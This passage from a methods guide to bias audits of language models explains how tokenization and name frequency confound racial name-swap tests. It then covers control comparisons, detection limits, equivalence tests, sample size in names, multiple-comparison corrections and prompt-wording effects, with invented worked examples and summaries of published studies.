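The most direct remedy is to pair each Black name with a White name that has the same token count and a similar frequency. The evaluator can adapt Nayeem and Rafiei's formula by dropping the term for race share. But few names may qualify. Among the 7,469 frequent names, 879 belonged mostly to Black women, and only about 12 of those (1.4 percent) were a single token in all 12 tokenizers, compared with about 214 names for White men. An and Rudinger wanted 30 names per group but found only 12 single-token names for Black women and eight for Hispanic women in the tokenizer that RoBERTa and GPT-2 share.

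Researchers sometimes have to relax their criteria to find enough names. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), an audit of job recommendations, excluded names that appeared fewer than 200 times in its main source and required at least 90 percent of a name's holders to belong to one group. To get enough Asian names, it had to add a second source and lower the 90 percent threshold to 80. *Bias in the Tails* reuses the resulting list. A minimum count removes the rarest names, but the remaining names can still differ greatly in frequency.

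The matched names may also be unrepresentative. Wolfe and Caliskan found that in C4, a large collection of web text, the median Black woman's name appeared 16,843 times and the median White woman's name 41,710 times. Matching on frequency therefore selects unusually common Black names, unusually rare White names, or both. A rare White name may suggest a particular class or religion, and a common Black name may also belong to many White women. So after matching, the evaluator needs to check again what class the names suggest and whether the model recognizes the intended race.

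*Stratifying* keeps all the names but compares only those with the same token status. Here is an invented audit with 40 White and 40 Black names, showing the rate of yes answers:

| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | 72.0% (30 names) | 71.5% (10 names) | 0.5 points |
| Split | 66.0% (10 names) | 65.5% (30 names) | 0.5 points |
| All names | 70.5% | 67.0% | 3.5 points |

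The raw gap is 3.5 points, but among names with the same token status it is only 0.5. The other 3 points arise because split names do 6 points worse in both groups, and 75 percent of the Black names are split compared with 25 percent of the White ones:

$$3.5 = 0.5 + (0.75 - 0.25) \times 6$$

Under the claim statement's margin of one point, the raw gap counts as unequal treatment and the stratified gap doesn't.

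Real results will rarely be this neat. If the gap were zero for single-token names and 2 points for split names, the average would depend on how the evaluator weighted the two groups. It would be 0.5 points with the White list's mix of names and 1.5 with the Black list's, so the weights would determine whether the result exceeds the margin. It's better to report the two gaps separately and to choose any weights before seeing the results.

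Splitting may not be the cause of the 6-point difference between single-token and split names, because split names are also rarer and may suggest a different class. Stratifying by token status removes only the part of these frequency and class differences that correlates with token status.

### Regression and comparisons within a group

A regression can adjust for several properties at once. For the hiring audit, the evaluator could fit

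$$\text{yes} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Black} + \beta_2\,\text{split} + \beta_3 \log(\text{frequency}) + \beta_4\,\text{length} + \text{error}$$

and read $\beta_1$ as the difference between Black and White names that are alike in the other three respects. With only race and token status in the equation, the invented audit gives −0.5 points for Black names and −6 for split ones.

Regression can't make up for a lack of comparable names. If $r$ is the correlation between race and token status, including both multiplies the variance of the estimated race effect by

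$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

In the invented audit, $r$ is 0.5, so the variance rises by a third. If 38 of the 40 White names were whole and 38 of the 40 Black names were split, $r$ would be 0.9 and the variance would be 5.3 times as large. The estimate would then depend heavily on the four exceptions. The regression would still produce an estimate, but a table of matched names would show how few names could be matched.

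The equation also assumes that each tenfold increase in frequency has the same effect, which may not hold. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that language models answering questions about people, foods and other entities did best on those that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in the training text, and worse on both rarer and more common ones. The study suggests that words with several meanings contribute to this pattern in Arabic. A straight line would miss the pattern, so sorting names into frequency bands is safer. The evaluator can also add a term for names that are both Black and split into several tokens, in case splitting affects the groups differently.

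Comparing single-token names with split names within one racial group gives a more direct estimate of how much name frequency and tokenization matter. If a model's rate of yes answers is 6 percentage points lower for split White names than for single-token White names, a difference between Black and White names can't explain the gap. Alternate spellings make useful pairs. For example, Emily is one token in many models, while Emilee may be split into "Emi" and "lee", though Emilee may also suggest a different class or age. An evaluator can reduce social meaning further by using rare surnames or invented strings. The next section covers invented strings along with control comparisons.

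The within-group comparison can't establish that race has no effect, and it has to be repeated for each version of a model. In one comparison, Nayeem and Rafiei found a clinical gap of 1.539 in the base version of Qwen3-4B and −0.056 after further training, although both versions used the same tokenizer.

### Why population counts are a poor substitute

Matching and regression both require a measure of frequency, and researchers usually take it from voter files, birth records or mortgage applications. But a model's response to a name depends on how often the name appeared in its training text, and in what contexts.

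A first name's census rank can be very different from how often it appears in the news. In the 1990 census figures that Shwartz and colleagues used, Hillary ranked 788th among first names and Richard seventh. In their count of news coverage, Hillary Clinton had 373,952 mentions and Richard Nixon 55,911. An evaluator who matched Hillary with another name by census rank would pair one of the most discussed names in American news with an obscure one.

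Name counts also depend on which text the evaluator uses. Wolfe and Caliskan found that Black women's names were more common than Asian women's names in a collection of books, with medians of 578 and 378, but less common in Wikipedia, with medians of 1,566 and 5,660. A name can also be an ordinary word, a place or a surname. Shwartz and colleagues found that GPT-2 wrote unusually distinctive text about people named Virginia and Irma, probably because Virginia is also a state and Irma was a widely reported hurricane.

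If a model's developers have published its training data, the evaluator can count how often each name appears in it. Otherwise, counts from several public text collections are a better proxy than voter records, especially if the result holds for each collection. Counting full names such as "Emily Walsh" as well as first names helps identify first names that mostly refer to one person.

### When a tokenization effect is still a harm

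A gap produced by tokenization can still be harmful, even though tokenization is a confound. In the invented audit, applicants with the Black names get 3.5 fewer interviews per 100 than applicants with the White names. Three of those lost interviews may have a technical explanation, but the applicants still lost them for a reason unrelated to their qualifications. An and Rudinger likewise argue that the fairness concern would remain if tokenization were the main cause, though such a cause might point to technical solutions.

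Frequency is arguably also part of what race means in a language model. Wolfe and Caliskan describe a group's frequency in text as one of the variables that make up race and gender in American culture. The same disagreement arises over class. If Black names are rare in the training text partly because publishers and websites have written less about Black people, an evaluator who adjusts for frequency removes one way that racial inequality affects the model. The adjusted gap would still be the right figure for a claim about the model's response to perceived race, but a claim about who loses interviews requires the unadjusted gap between lists that reflect each group's usual names.

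The name lists can exaggerate this harm because they give each name equal weight, however many people have it. Suppose 30 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of White applicants have split names. A 6-point penalty for split names would then lower the average score of Black applicants relative to White applicants by (0.30 − 0.15) × 6 = 0.9 points, well below the 3 points in the invented audit. The penalty would affect White applicants with unusual names but not Black applicants named Michael. To estimate the harm to a real group of applicants, the evaluator has to weight each name by the number of applicants in the group who have it.

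The cause also affects which repair is likely to work. An and Rudinger retrained BERT on examples in which names were spread evenly across races, genders and token counts, and the model still treated the groups differently. They concluded that the differences mostly came from the original training. A company that uses a model for hiring can more simply replace each name with an applicant number before the model reads the résumé. This removes the effects of the name's racial association, frequency and tokenization, but leaves any racial information in the rest of the résumé.

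## Control comparisons and the number of names needed

Matching, stratifying and regression remove only the confounds that the evaluator has thought of and measured. A *negative control* can expose others by comparing prompts in which the attribute is the same. If the answers still differ, something other than the attribute caused the difference. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests whether models have memorized benchmark questions, uses such a control. It scores never-published questions in the same way as the public ones, and memorization can't explain any gap that appears on the unpublished questions.

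### Negative controls and the explanations they test

For the hiring prompt, the evaluator could run these comparisons:

| Control comparison | Example | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt twice | Emily Walsh and Emily Walsh | Answers vary at random |
| Two names from the same group | Emily Walsh and Allison Walsh | Any change of name affects the answer |
| A common and a rare name from the same group | Emily Walsh and a White name as rare as Lakisha | Rarity affects the answer |
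| A name and an invented string | Emily Walsh and Zephyrox Walsh | Unfamiliar spelling affects the answer |
| A changed number or hobby | Applicant 4127 and applicant 4182 | Any small edit affects the answer |
| A name and no name | Emily Walsh and "the applicant" | Adding a name affects the answer |

Running the same prompt repeatedly measures how often the answer changes by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* calls this rate the noise floor. It cites an audit in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7 percent of repeated runs overall, and in 17.9 percent of runs that tested caution with controlled substances. If such an agent changes 10 percent of its answers after a name swap, the name probably explains few of the changes. Random changes mostly cancel out when an audit compares two averages, so the noise floor matters most for audits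 that count changed answers.

Comparing White names with each other shows how much individual names matter. The evaluator can draw two lists of White names, each as long as the lists in the audit, compute the gap between their results, and repeat this with new random draws. If gaps of 3 points are common, a 3-point gap between White and Black names is weak evidence of a response to race.

Suppose the Black names in a test are rarer than the White names, and the model answers yes 3 percentage points less often for them. If it also answers yes 2 points less often for equally rare White names than for the original White names, rarity could account for about two thirds of the racial gap, provided it has the same effect in both groups.

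Invented names belong to no racial group, but using them can also change how a model responds for other reasons. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether a Qwen model could tell when two names referred to the same person. With real names, the model did 28 points worse on pairs in Devanagari script than in Latin script. With 600 invented people, whose names recombined parts of real Marathi names, the difference shrank to 5 points. But the model answered "different" for almost every invented pair, so the smaller difference was hard to interpret. Similarly, a hiring model that rejected everyone with an invented name would show no gap between two invented names, however it treated real ones.

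If a control comparison changes a number or hobby, that detail has to be irrelevant to the decision. An applicant number is suitable, but years of experience are not, because they are legitimate evidence. Vohra and Ravikiran had their models rank four copies of one application that differed in a hobby or a neighborhood, under names from a single racial group. The models ranked all four equally every time, just as they did when the names came from four racial groups, so the ties across racial groups are not evidence about race in particular.

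The evaluator can also subtract the effect of a neutral control word. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the neutral word "standing" at the same place in a prompt and measured the change in F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1. Averaged over five models, F1 rose by 0.102 with "Black" and 0.025 with "White", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". Subtracting the control leaves increases of 0.110 for "Black" and 0.033 for "White", so adding a word doesn't by itself explain the shifts. But another neutral word might have had a different effect.

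Removing the name can help show which group the model treats differently. If a model approves 70 percent of profiles with White names and 67 percent with Black names, an approval rate of 70 percent without a name suggests a penalty for Black names, while a rate of 67 percent suggests a bonus for White names. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI peer review, collected 2,500 responses without an author's name to compare with 400,000 that used one of 40 names. This baseline is imperfect because a profile without a name is unusual. Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that adding any name can shift the answers, so the rates for both groups of names may be higher than the no-name rate, or both may be lower.

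### A pattern that also appeared without racial cues

In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) used several of these controls on ColBERTv2, a model that scores documents for a search engine. ColBERTv2 finds the best match in the document for each token in the search query, then adds up the match scores, so Kong could split any change in the total score into the contributions of individual query words.

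The queries had the form "Who is an experienced doctor?", and each document was a one-sentence professional profile. Combining 33 professions, 120 pairs of names and 14 profile templates gave 55,440 name swaps. Swapping the name changed the contributions of "who", "is", "an" and the question mark 1.44 times as much as those of "experienced" and the profession. An evaluator could mistake this ratio for a sign of bias, because the words whose contributions changed most have nothing to do with qualifications.

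To find out whether the pattern was specific to names, Kong made other edits to a smaller set of profiles:

| Edit | Ratio | Average change in total score |
|---|---|---|
| One name to another | 1.39 | 11.4% |
| "Ten" to another number, original profiles | 1.40 | 1.5% |
| "Ten" to another number, profiles rewritten to include "ten" | 1.61 | 1.5% |
| Name to an invented string | 1.59 | 13.7% |
| One adjective to another | 1.17 | 3.4% |
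| One institution to another | 0.92 | 4.7% |

Changing numbers and invented strings produced the same pattern as changing names, so the ratio alone can't show that the model responded to identity. Changing names moved the total score more than seven times as much as changing numbers, but changing invented strings moved it even more. In the full set of swaps, swapping names across racial groups changed the score only 1.09 times as much as swapping names within the same group, so most of the change seems to come from replacing one name with any other.

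Kong also tried to predict each name's effect on the function words (such as "who") from the other 59 names in the study. Labels for race and gender explained 10.9 percent of the variation between names, and sequences of one to three letters explained 12.8 percent. Gender alone explained 14.3 percent, and letters and labels together explained 18.6 percent. Kong did not test whether these figures differ significantly. Spelling and social associations are also correlated, so these results don't show which of them causes a name's effect.

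An earlier draft of the study reached a different conclusion because of two programming errors. One left out part of the model. The other replaced "ten" inside longer words, turning "extensive" into "exfifteensive", which ruined the number control. After the corrections, the main ratio barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.44, but the ratio for names in the control experiment fell from 1.81 to 1.39. The failure of the controls was therefore not visible in the main result. Evaluators should read a sample of their finished control prompts before running them.

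The study covers one retrieval model in a nonstandard configuration, and the model scores documents instead of making decisions about applicants. Each control used only five pairs of words or names. The 95 percent interval for the difference in ratios between names and invented strings runs from −0.57 to 0.13, so the two ratios could still differ considerably.

### Dialect or any non-standard text

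Controls are just as useful for cues other than names. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the people who produced them. The models linked African American English with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminal convictions. But the models might have reacted the same way to any dialect, or to any departure from standard English.

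The researchers tested both explanations by measuring how much more strongly the models associated a text than its standard version with stereotypes about Black people recorded in 1933. Higher scores mean a stronger association:

| Experiment | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Translated stories | African American English | 0.029 |
| | Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| | Indian English | 0.006 (not significant) |
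| Random errors | African American English | 0.097 |
| | Standard English with about a quarter of the words altered | 0.048 |
| Single features | "finna", from African American English | 0.070 |
| | "fixin to", from Southern dialects | 0.033 |
| | "he am going", which is not a feature of the dialect | −0.005 (not significant) |

These results are good evidence that the models responded to African American English in particular. The models also predicted the text with random errors less well than the African American English. If the score simply rose as text departed further from standard English, the text with random errors should have scored higher.

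Even so, random errors produced about half the effect, so part of it may be a general reaction to non-standard text. Subtracting that half automatically would be wrong, because some of the random errors resemble real features of the dialect, such as a missing "is". The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. RoBERTa reacted almost as strongly to Indian English (0.046) as to African American English (0.053), and T5 had no significant reaction to any of the three dialects in the translated stories.

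Hofmann and colleagues ran these controls only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, although their main experiments included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The significance tests treat 90 measurements as independent, but the measurements came from nine prompt wordings and ten versions of three models.

### Checking that the audit can detect bias

An audit may find no gap because the model is fair or because the audit could not detect a gap. A *positive control* helps distinguish these cases by including a difference that the audit should detect.

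*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a résumé audit of three current models, first confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidate quality. For the administrative post, an evaluator could compare the original profile with one that has no degree and no office experience. If the model gives both the same answer, its equal treatment of Emily and Lakisha is weak evidence of fairness. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that most of its models shortlisted every candidate, so those models could not show a gap between groups.

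*Minimal But Conditional* then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, relaxing the prompt, and adding the kind of "culture fit" language that real employers use. Weaker candidates make a good test because a name is more likely to change a close decision than to cause an outstanding applicant to be rejected. Racial and gender bias remained very small under all these conditions, which is stronger evidence of fair treatment than a null result from a single prompt. The open-weight model did react to a few explicit signals of minority status, though. The only systematic preference was for candidates who seemed more experienced, and most of it came from how the résumés were built.

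An audit can be far too small to detect a 1-point gap between names even when the model distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. To test for this, the evaluator can plant a disparity, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their ranking data. One way is to change yes to no in the recorded answers for a random 2 percent of all the profiles with Black names, then rerun the analysis. If the analysis finds a significant gap in 80 of 100 such trials, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a disparity of that size. Planting a disparity tests only the analysis, so the evaluator still needs a manipulation check to see whether the model recognized the names.

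### Detection limits and equivalence tests

The *detection limit* is the smallest difference that an audit could reliably have found. For the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detection, it is approximately

$$\text{detection limit} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test with yes-or-no answers, the standard error was 0.167 percentage points, so the detection limit was about 0.47 points. The first study in the pain management audit covered only six cases and was much less precise. No difference remained significant after correction, but the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 points in how often the models recommended strong opioids.

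A non-significant result can't establish equal treatment, and a significant difference may be too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computations, points out that with more than 11,000 pairs of trials, even a trivial effect will differ significantly from zero.

An *equivalence test* asks whether the gap is smaller than a margin that the evaluator has chosen. It combines two one-sided tests. One tests whether the gap lies above the negative margin, and the other whether it lies below the positive margin. Both succeed at the 5 percent level when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. The hiring audit's claim statement sets a margin of 1 percentage point, which gives these verdicts on four invented results:

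| Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.29 to 0.89 | −0.19 to 0.79 | Any gap is within the margin |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.88 to 1.48 | −0.69 to 1.29 | Inconclusive |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.34 to 0.66 | There is a gap, but it is within the margin |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.41 to 2.59 | 1.51 to 2.49 | The gap exceeds the margin |

The first two audits found the same gap, which was not significant in either, but only the more precise audit supports a claim of equal treatment.

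The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Vohra and Ravikiran used 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking disparity in an earlier study of charitable aid. After they added more data for hiring, they could rule out a penalty of that size for Black names. In lending and medical triage, the detection limits were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 could have gone unnoticed.

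Some researchers instead report the smallest margin that their data would support, which is 0.79 points for the first invented audit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a figure like this only rules out larger effects. It doesn't show that the remaining effect is too small to matter, because nobody decided in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter.

A margin also needs a justification. The pain management audit started with 1 point on a 10-point pain scale, half the change that patients with chronic pain consider important. The audit describes this margin as generous for measuring bias, so it also tested narrower ones. In its second study, 237 of 238 comparisons on 50 clinician-written cases were equivalent within a quarter of a point.

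### Why names are often the effective sample

Both the detection limit and the equivalence test depend on the standard error, which an evaluator can easily underestimate. Asking about Lakisha Washington in 1,000 prompts gives a precise estimate of how the model treats that name, but a much less precise estimate of how it treats Black names in general, because any effect peculiar to that name is present in every answer.

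Suppose the model rates applicants from 1 to 5. The rating for prompt $j$ with name $i$ from group $g$ is

$$y_{gij} = \mu_g + u_{gi} + \varepsilon_{gij}$$

Here $\mu_g$ is the group's average, $u_{gi}$ is the name's own departure from that average, and $\varepsilon_{gij}$ is the remaining noise between prompts. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the names' departures and $e$ that of the noise. Averaging $m$ prompts for one name reduces the variance of the noise to $e^2/m$, but leaves $s^2$ unchanged. Averaging over $k$ names then divides both by $k$. The audit compares two groups, so the variance of the difference is twice as large:

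$$\text{variance} = 2\left(\frac{s^2}{k} + \frac{e^2}{km}\right)$$

The number of prompts appears only in the second term. With $s = 0.2$ and $e = 1$, the standard errors are:

| Names per group | Prompts per name | Ratings per group | Standard error | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.134 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.127 | 0.36 |
| 5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.126 | 0.35 |
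| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.18 |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.045 | 0.13 |

Ten times as many prompts barely improve the audit with five names per group. Spreading the original 1,000 ratings over 40 names cuts the standard error by more than half at no extra cost. (With only five names per group, the multiplier for the detection limit should be about 3.2 instead of 2.8, so the limits in those rows are somewhat too low.)

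Treating all the ratings as independent hides the problem. In the first row, it would give a standard error of 0.046, about a third of the correct figure. A gap of 0.134 would then look highly significant, although differences of that size arise routinely from the choice of names. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, calls this error pseudoreplication and gives a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish for its size:

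$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m - 1), \qquad \rho = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

In the first row, $\rho$ is 0.038 and the design effect is about 8.7, so 1,000 ratings provide only as much information as 116 independent ones.

The evaluator can rearrange the variance formula to find the number of names needed for a detection limit $D$:

$$k = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times (s^2 + e^2/m)}{D^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 0.1 rating points would take 79 names per group with 100 prompts per name, and 63 even with unlimited prompts. Researchers can estimate $s$ and $e$ from a small pilot. For example, if the name averages in the pilot have a variance of 0.05, and each average covers 100 prompts with $e = 1$, then $s^2 = 0.05 - e^2/100 = 0.04$.

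The spread between names doesn't always matter this much. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, it was only 0.004 standard deviations of the outcome, so adding names would have made little difference to their precision. The spread also matters less for narrower claims. The claim statement for the hiring audit covers only the names tested, and a description of how the model treated two lists needs no allowance for other names. But interpreting the gap as a response to race treats each name as one example of a racial signal, so the spread between names matters.

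Prompts are a sample, just as names are, so if the racial gap varies from one job description to another, adding names won't reduce the error from that variation. The pain management audit has six cases, so a test that treats each case as one observation can't produce a two-sided p-value below 2/64, or 0.031. That isn't low enough to remain significant after correction for the audit's seven comparisons between patient identities, however many times the models answer.

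### Comparing names instead of answers

The simplest way to respect the real sample size is to average the answers for each name and then compare the two lists of averages. A *mixed-effects model* does the same job more flexibly. For the hiring audit, it could be

$$\text{yes} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Black} + u_{\text{name}} + v_{\text{prompt}} + \text{error}$$

where $u_{\text{name}}$ and $v_{\text{prompt}}$ are *random effects*, which let each name and each prompt have its own average. The uncertainty of $\beta_1$ then reflects the number of names as well as the number of answers. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a mixed-effects model to study choices between two names, because the language models it tested strongly favored whichever name came first.

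These models can be unstable because each name belongs to only one racial group, which makes name effects hard to separate from the effect of race. When Vohra and Ravikiran fitted one to their additional hiring data, it attributed the variation to names and gave an interval five times as wide as before, despite four times as much data. They replaced it with a model that groups errors by the set of applications ranked together. That model gave consistent results, but its interval doesn't account for variation between names.

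A permutation test is easier to defend when there are few names. The evaluator reassigns the names to two lists in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. An audit with three names per group allows only 20 such assignments, so its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Leaving out one name at a time shows whether a single name produced the result. In a hypothetical audit with five names per group and 1,000 prompts per name, the rate of yes answers is 70 percent for all five White names and four of the Black names, but 50 percent for the fifth Black name. The gap between the groups is 4 points, and dropping that fifth name removes it. The gap looks certain if the 10,000 answers are treated as independent, because the standard error is then 0.9 points, but the standard error rises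 to 4 points if the names are treated as the sample.

When Vohra and Ravikiran left out each of their 40 names in turn, none of their main estimates changed by more than 0.02. *What's in a Name?* (2024), an early audit of language models, found significant disparities in most of its scenarios and concluded that they were systematic rather than caused by a few outlying names. Evaluators should report how the results change when each name is left out, but they shouldn't drop an outlier just because it changes the result, since an unusually low score for one name may reflect a harm to people with that name.

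### Correcting for many comparisons

Audits usually compare several groups on several tasks, and each comparison is another chance for a false alarm. With 36 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 0.84$$

even if the model treats every group equally.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a résumé audit with 18 planned comparisons per model, used a threshold of 0.05 / 18, or about 0.0028. The *Holm procedure* is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of any false positive. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false positives among the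 significant results. For $n$ tests, it finds the largest rank $i$ whose p-value is no greater than $0.05 \times i/n$, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30. At the 0.05 level, one is significant under the Bonferroni correction, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The evaluator therefore has to choose the method, and the set of tests it covers, before looking at the results. The pain management audit applied Holm within each group of seven comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg across all 1,386.

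Agreement between comparisons can also be misleading. The seven comparisons in each group used the same White male patients as a reference. If the models happened to give those patients unusually high scores, all seven gaps would be in the same direction, which could look like seven separate findings of bias.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false positives but makes real differences easier to miss. With 18 comparisons, a Bonferroni correction raises the detection limit from 2.8 to about 3.8 standard errors. An evaluator who wants to claim equal treatment should therefore use an equivalence test rather than rely on a nonsignificant result.

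## Testing the wording, the answer format and the model's recognition of a test

A gap can remain after every control comparison and still depend on how the evaluator asked the question. In the hiring prompt, the evaluator asks whether to interview one applicant and allows only yes or no. Another evaluator might ask for a rating from 1 to 5, or present Emily and Lakisha together and ask which to interview. If the model favors White names under only one of these prompts, the evaluator can't report a general preference for White applicants.

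### Writing paraphrases that keep the meaning

A *paraphrase test* reruns the audit in different words and compares the gaps. Each variant has to keep the same evidence and ask for the same decision. Some possible changes to the hiring prompt are:

| Change | Example | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Emily Walsh finished college and has worked in offices for five years." | Yes |
| New order | The question comes before the profile | Yes |
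| Reversed question | "Should the employer turn her down without an interview?" | Yes, if the evaluator also reverses the answers |
| Different decision | "Should the employer hire her?" | No, because hiring is a bigger commitment than an interview |
| Added evidence | "Emily Walsh is a capable office worker." | No, because the original doesn't call her capable |

The reversed question detects a model that answers yes more often for certain names regardless of the question. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, had models rate places on topics such as how smart the residents are. It repeated the ratings with a reworded introduction, paraphrased topics, a coarser scale and a reversed scale. GPT-6 Luna gave lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality under every variant except the reversed scale. The models also rated temperature and infant mortality,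 which have known answers, and those ratings tracked the facts under every variant. An evaluator can similarly repeat the positive control with an unqualified applicant under each wording of the hiring prompt. If the model stops rejecting that applicant, it is probably misinterpreting the new wording.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote their variants by hand. They changed tenses and punctuation, replaced words with synonyms, switched between active and passive voice, and added phrases that did not change the main content. A small group of experts then voted on which variants to keep. They did not use the model's answers to choose the wordings. This matters because an evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt until a gap appears can make almost any model look biased.

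Researchers can also create variants by combining parts of a prompt. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions each of a prompt's opening, instructions and closing, and put the parts in two orders. This gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 variants with little effort. But the scenario in the middle stayed the same, so the method can't show whether a gap depends on how the prompt describes the job or the applicant.

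### How much wording changed earlier results

Seshadri and colleagues tested RoBERTa, the 2019 model, on four tasks. In one of them, the model filled a gap in a sentence, and the researchers measured how many character traits it linked more strongly with men than with women:

| Sentence | Positive traits linked more with men | Negative traits linked more with men |
|---|---|---|
| "[Person] is [trait]" | 21.7% | 21.1% |
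| "[Person] was [trait]" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "[Person] can be described as [trait]" | 6.1% | 2.7% |

Changing "is" to "was" reversed the conclusion about which gender the model associates with most traits. Across four tasks, changes in average bias measures ranged from an 81 percent decrease to a 162 percent increase.

In a sentiment task, 13 of 40 rewordings led to a different conclusion from the original sentence. In nine of the 13, a significant difference in favor of men became nonsignificant. The change in these cases may have been small, since two similar gaps can fall on either side of the significance threshold. Only one rewording changed a significant difference in favor of men into one in favor of women.

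Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 12 models on 2,016 questions about gender from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social bias. They used nine formats, which differed only in the task instruction and whether the answer options had capital or lowercase letters. For questions that contained enough information to answer them, the bias score was the model's accuracy when the correct answer fitted a stereotype minus its accuracy when it contradicted one. The gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across formats ranged from 12.7 to 34.1 points, on a scale from −100 to 100. Adding four solved examples to the prompt reduced this gap for ten models and increased it for two.

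The format also affected how models compared with each other. On questions without enough information to answer, the correlation between models' bias scores under two formats was as low as −0.18, so a developer looking for the least biased model could have chosen a different one depending on the format. When there were no solved examples, for every model, more than half of the questions got a different answer under at least one format.

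However, these models were weak. Even with solved examples, seven of the 12 answered only 32 to 36 percent of the answerable questions correctly, about what guessing among three options would produce. Guessed answers are likely to be unstable, so the results probably overstate how sensitive current models are.

*BiAxisBias* (2026) separates the effect of wording from random variation. It reports instability of 10.5 percent across three wordings and 6.3 percent when the same request was repeated, so about 60 percent of the apparent wording effect appeared even when the wording stayed the same.

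### Reporting gaps that differ between wordings

Suppose the hiring audit uses five wordings and finds these (invented) gaps in favor of White names, each with a standard error of 0.5 points:

| Wording | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The evaluator can first test whether the gaps differ by more than chance. If their errors are independent, this statistic should be below 9.49 in 95 percent of audits where wording has no effect:

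$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(\text{gap}_i - \text{average})^2}{\text{standard error}^2} = \frac{2.58}{0.25} = 10.3$$

Here it is slightly above that threshold, so wording probably matters. How much uncertainty to report depends on the claim. If the conclusion covers only these five wordings, the average has a 95 percent interval of 1.16 to 2.04 points, which is above the claim statement's margin of 1 point. If the five wordings represent all reasonable ways to ask the question, the differences between them also count as error, and the interval widens to 0.60 to 2.60. With this wider interval, the evaluator can still say that the model favors White names, but not that the gap exceeds the margin. Ten wordings with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to 1.03 to 2.17.

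The evaluator should publish all five gaps. Reporting only wording C would exaggerate the problem, and dropping wording D as an outlier would hide a prompt under which the model treats the two groups almost equally. If a company uses one fixed prompt in its hiring product, the gap under that prompt matters more to its applicants than the average gap.

Using many prompts is better than repeating a few when the number of requests is fixed. *BiAxisBias* found an average error of less than 2 percentage points with requests spread across many prompts and 10.63 points with requests concentrated on a few.

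### How a racial label can distort the answer

Some tests state a person's race instead of suggesting it with a name. The label can then affect the answer simply because it is unusual, regardless of the race it indicates. English texts often mention race when a person isn't White and omit it when the person is, a pattern linguists call *markedness*. A model's training data probably contains "the president" far more often than "the White president".

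In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) looked for distortions in tests that insert racial labels into ready-made sentences. Models classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers used six groups and three sets of sentences: one about heritage and culture, one describing occupations, such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons", and one of short statements about a person. They trained ten models on a standard sentiment dataset, five times each, and tested six models by prompting alone.

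For each group, they calculated how often a model misread positive or neutral sentences as negative, then subtracted the average across groups. If the rate were 14 percent for White sentences and averaged 10 percent over all six groups, the White gap would be 4 points. With the heritage and culture sentences, this gap was significantly above zero for most of the ten trained models. All ten were also less likely to misread White sentences as positive. The pattern was weaker in the other two sets, and in the occupation sentences it consisted mostly of fewer positive readings. Prompting gave similar but noisier results. Sentences labeled African American often showed the same pattern as those labeled White.

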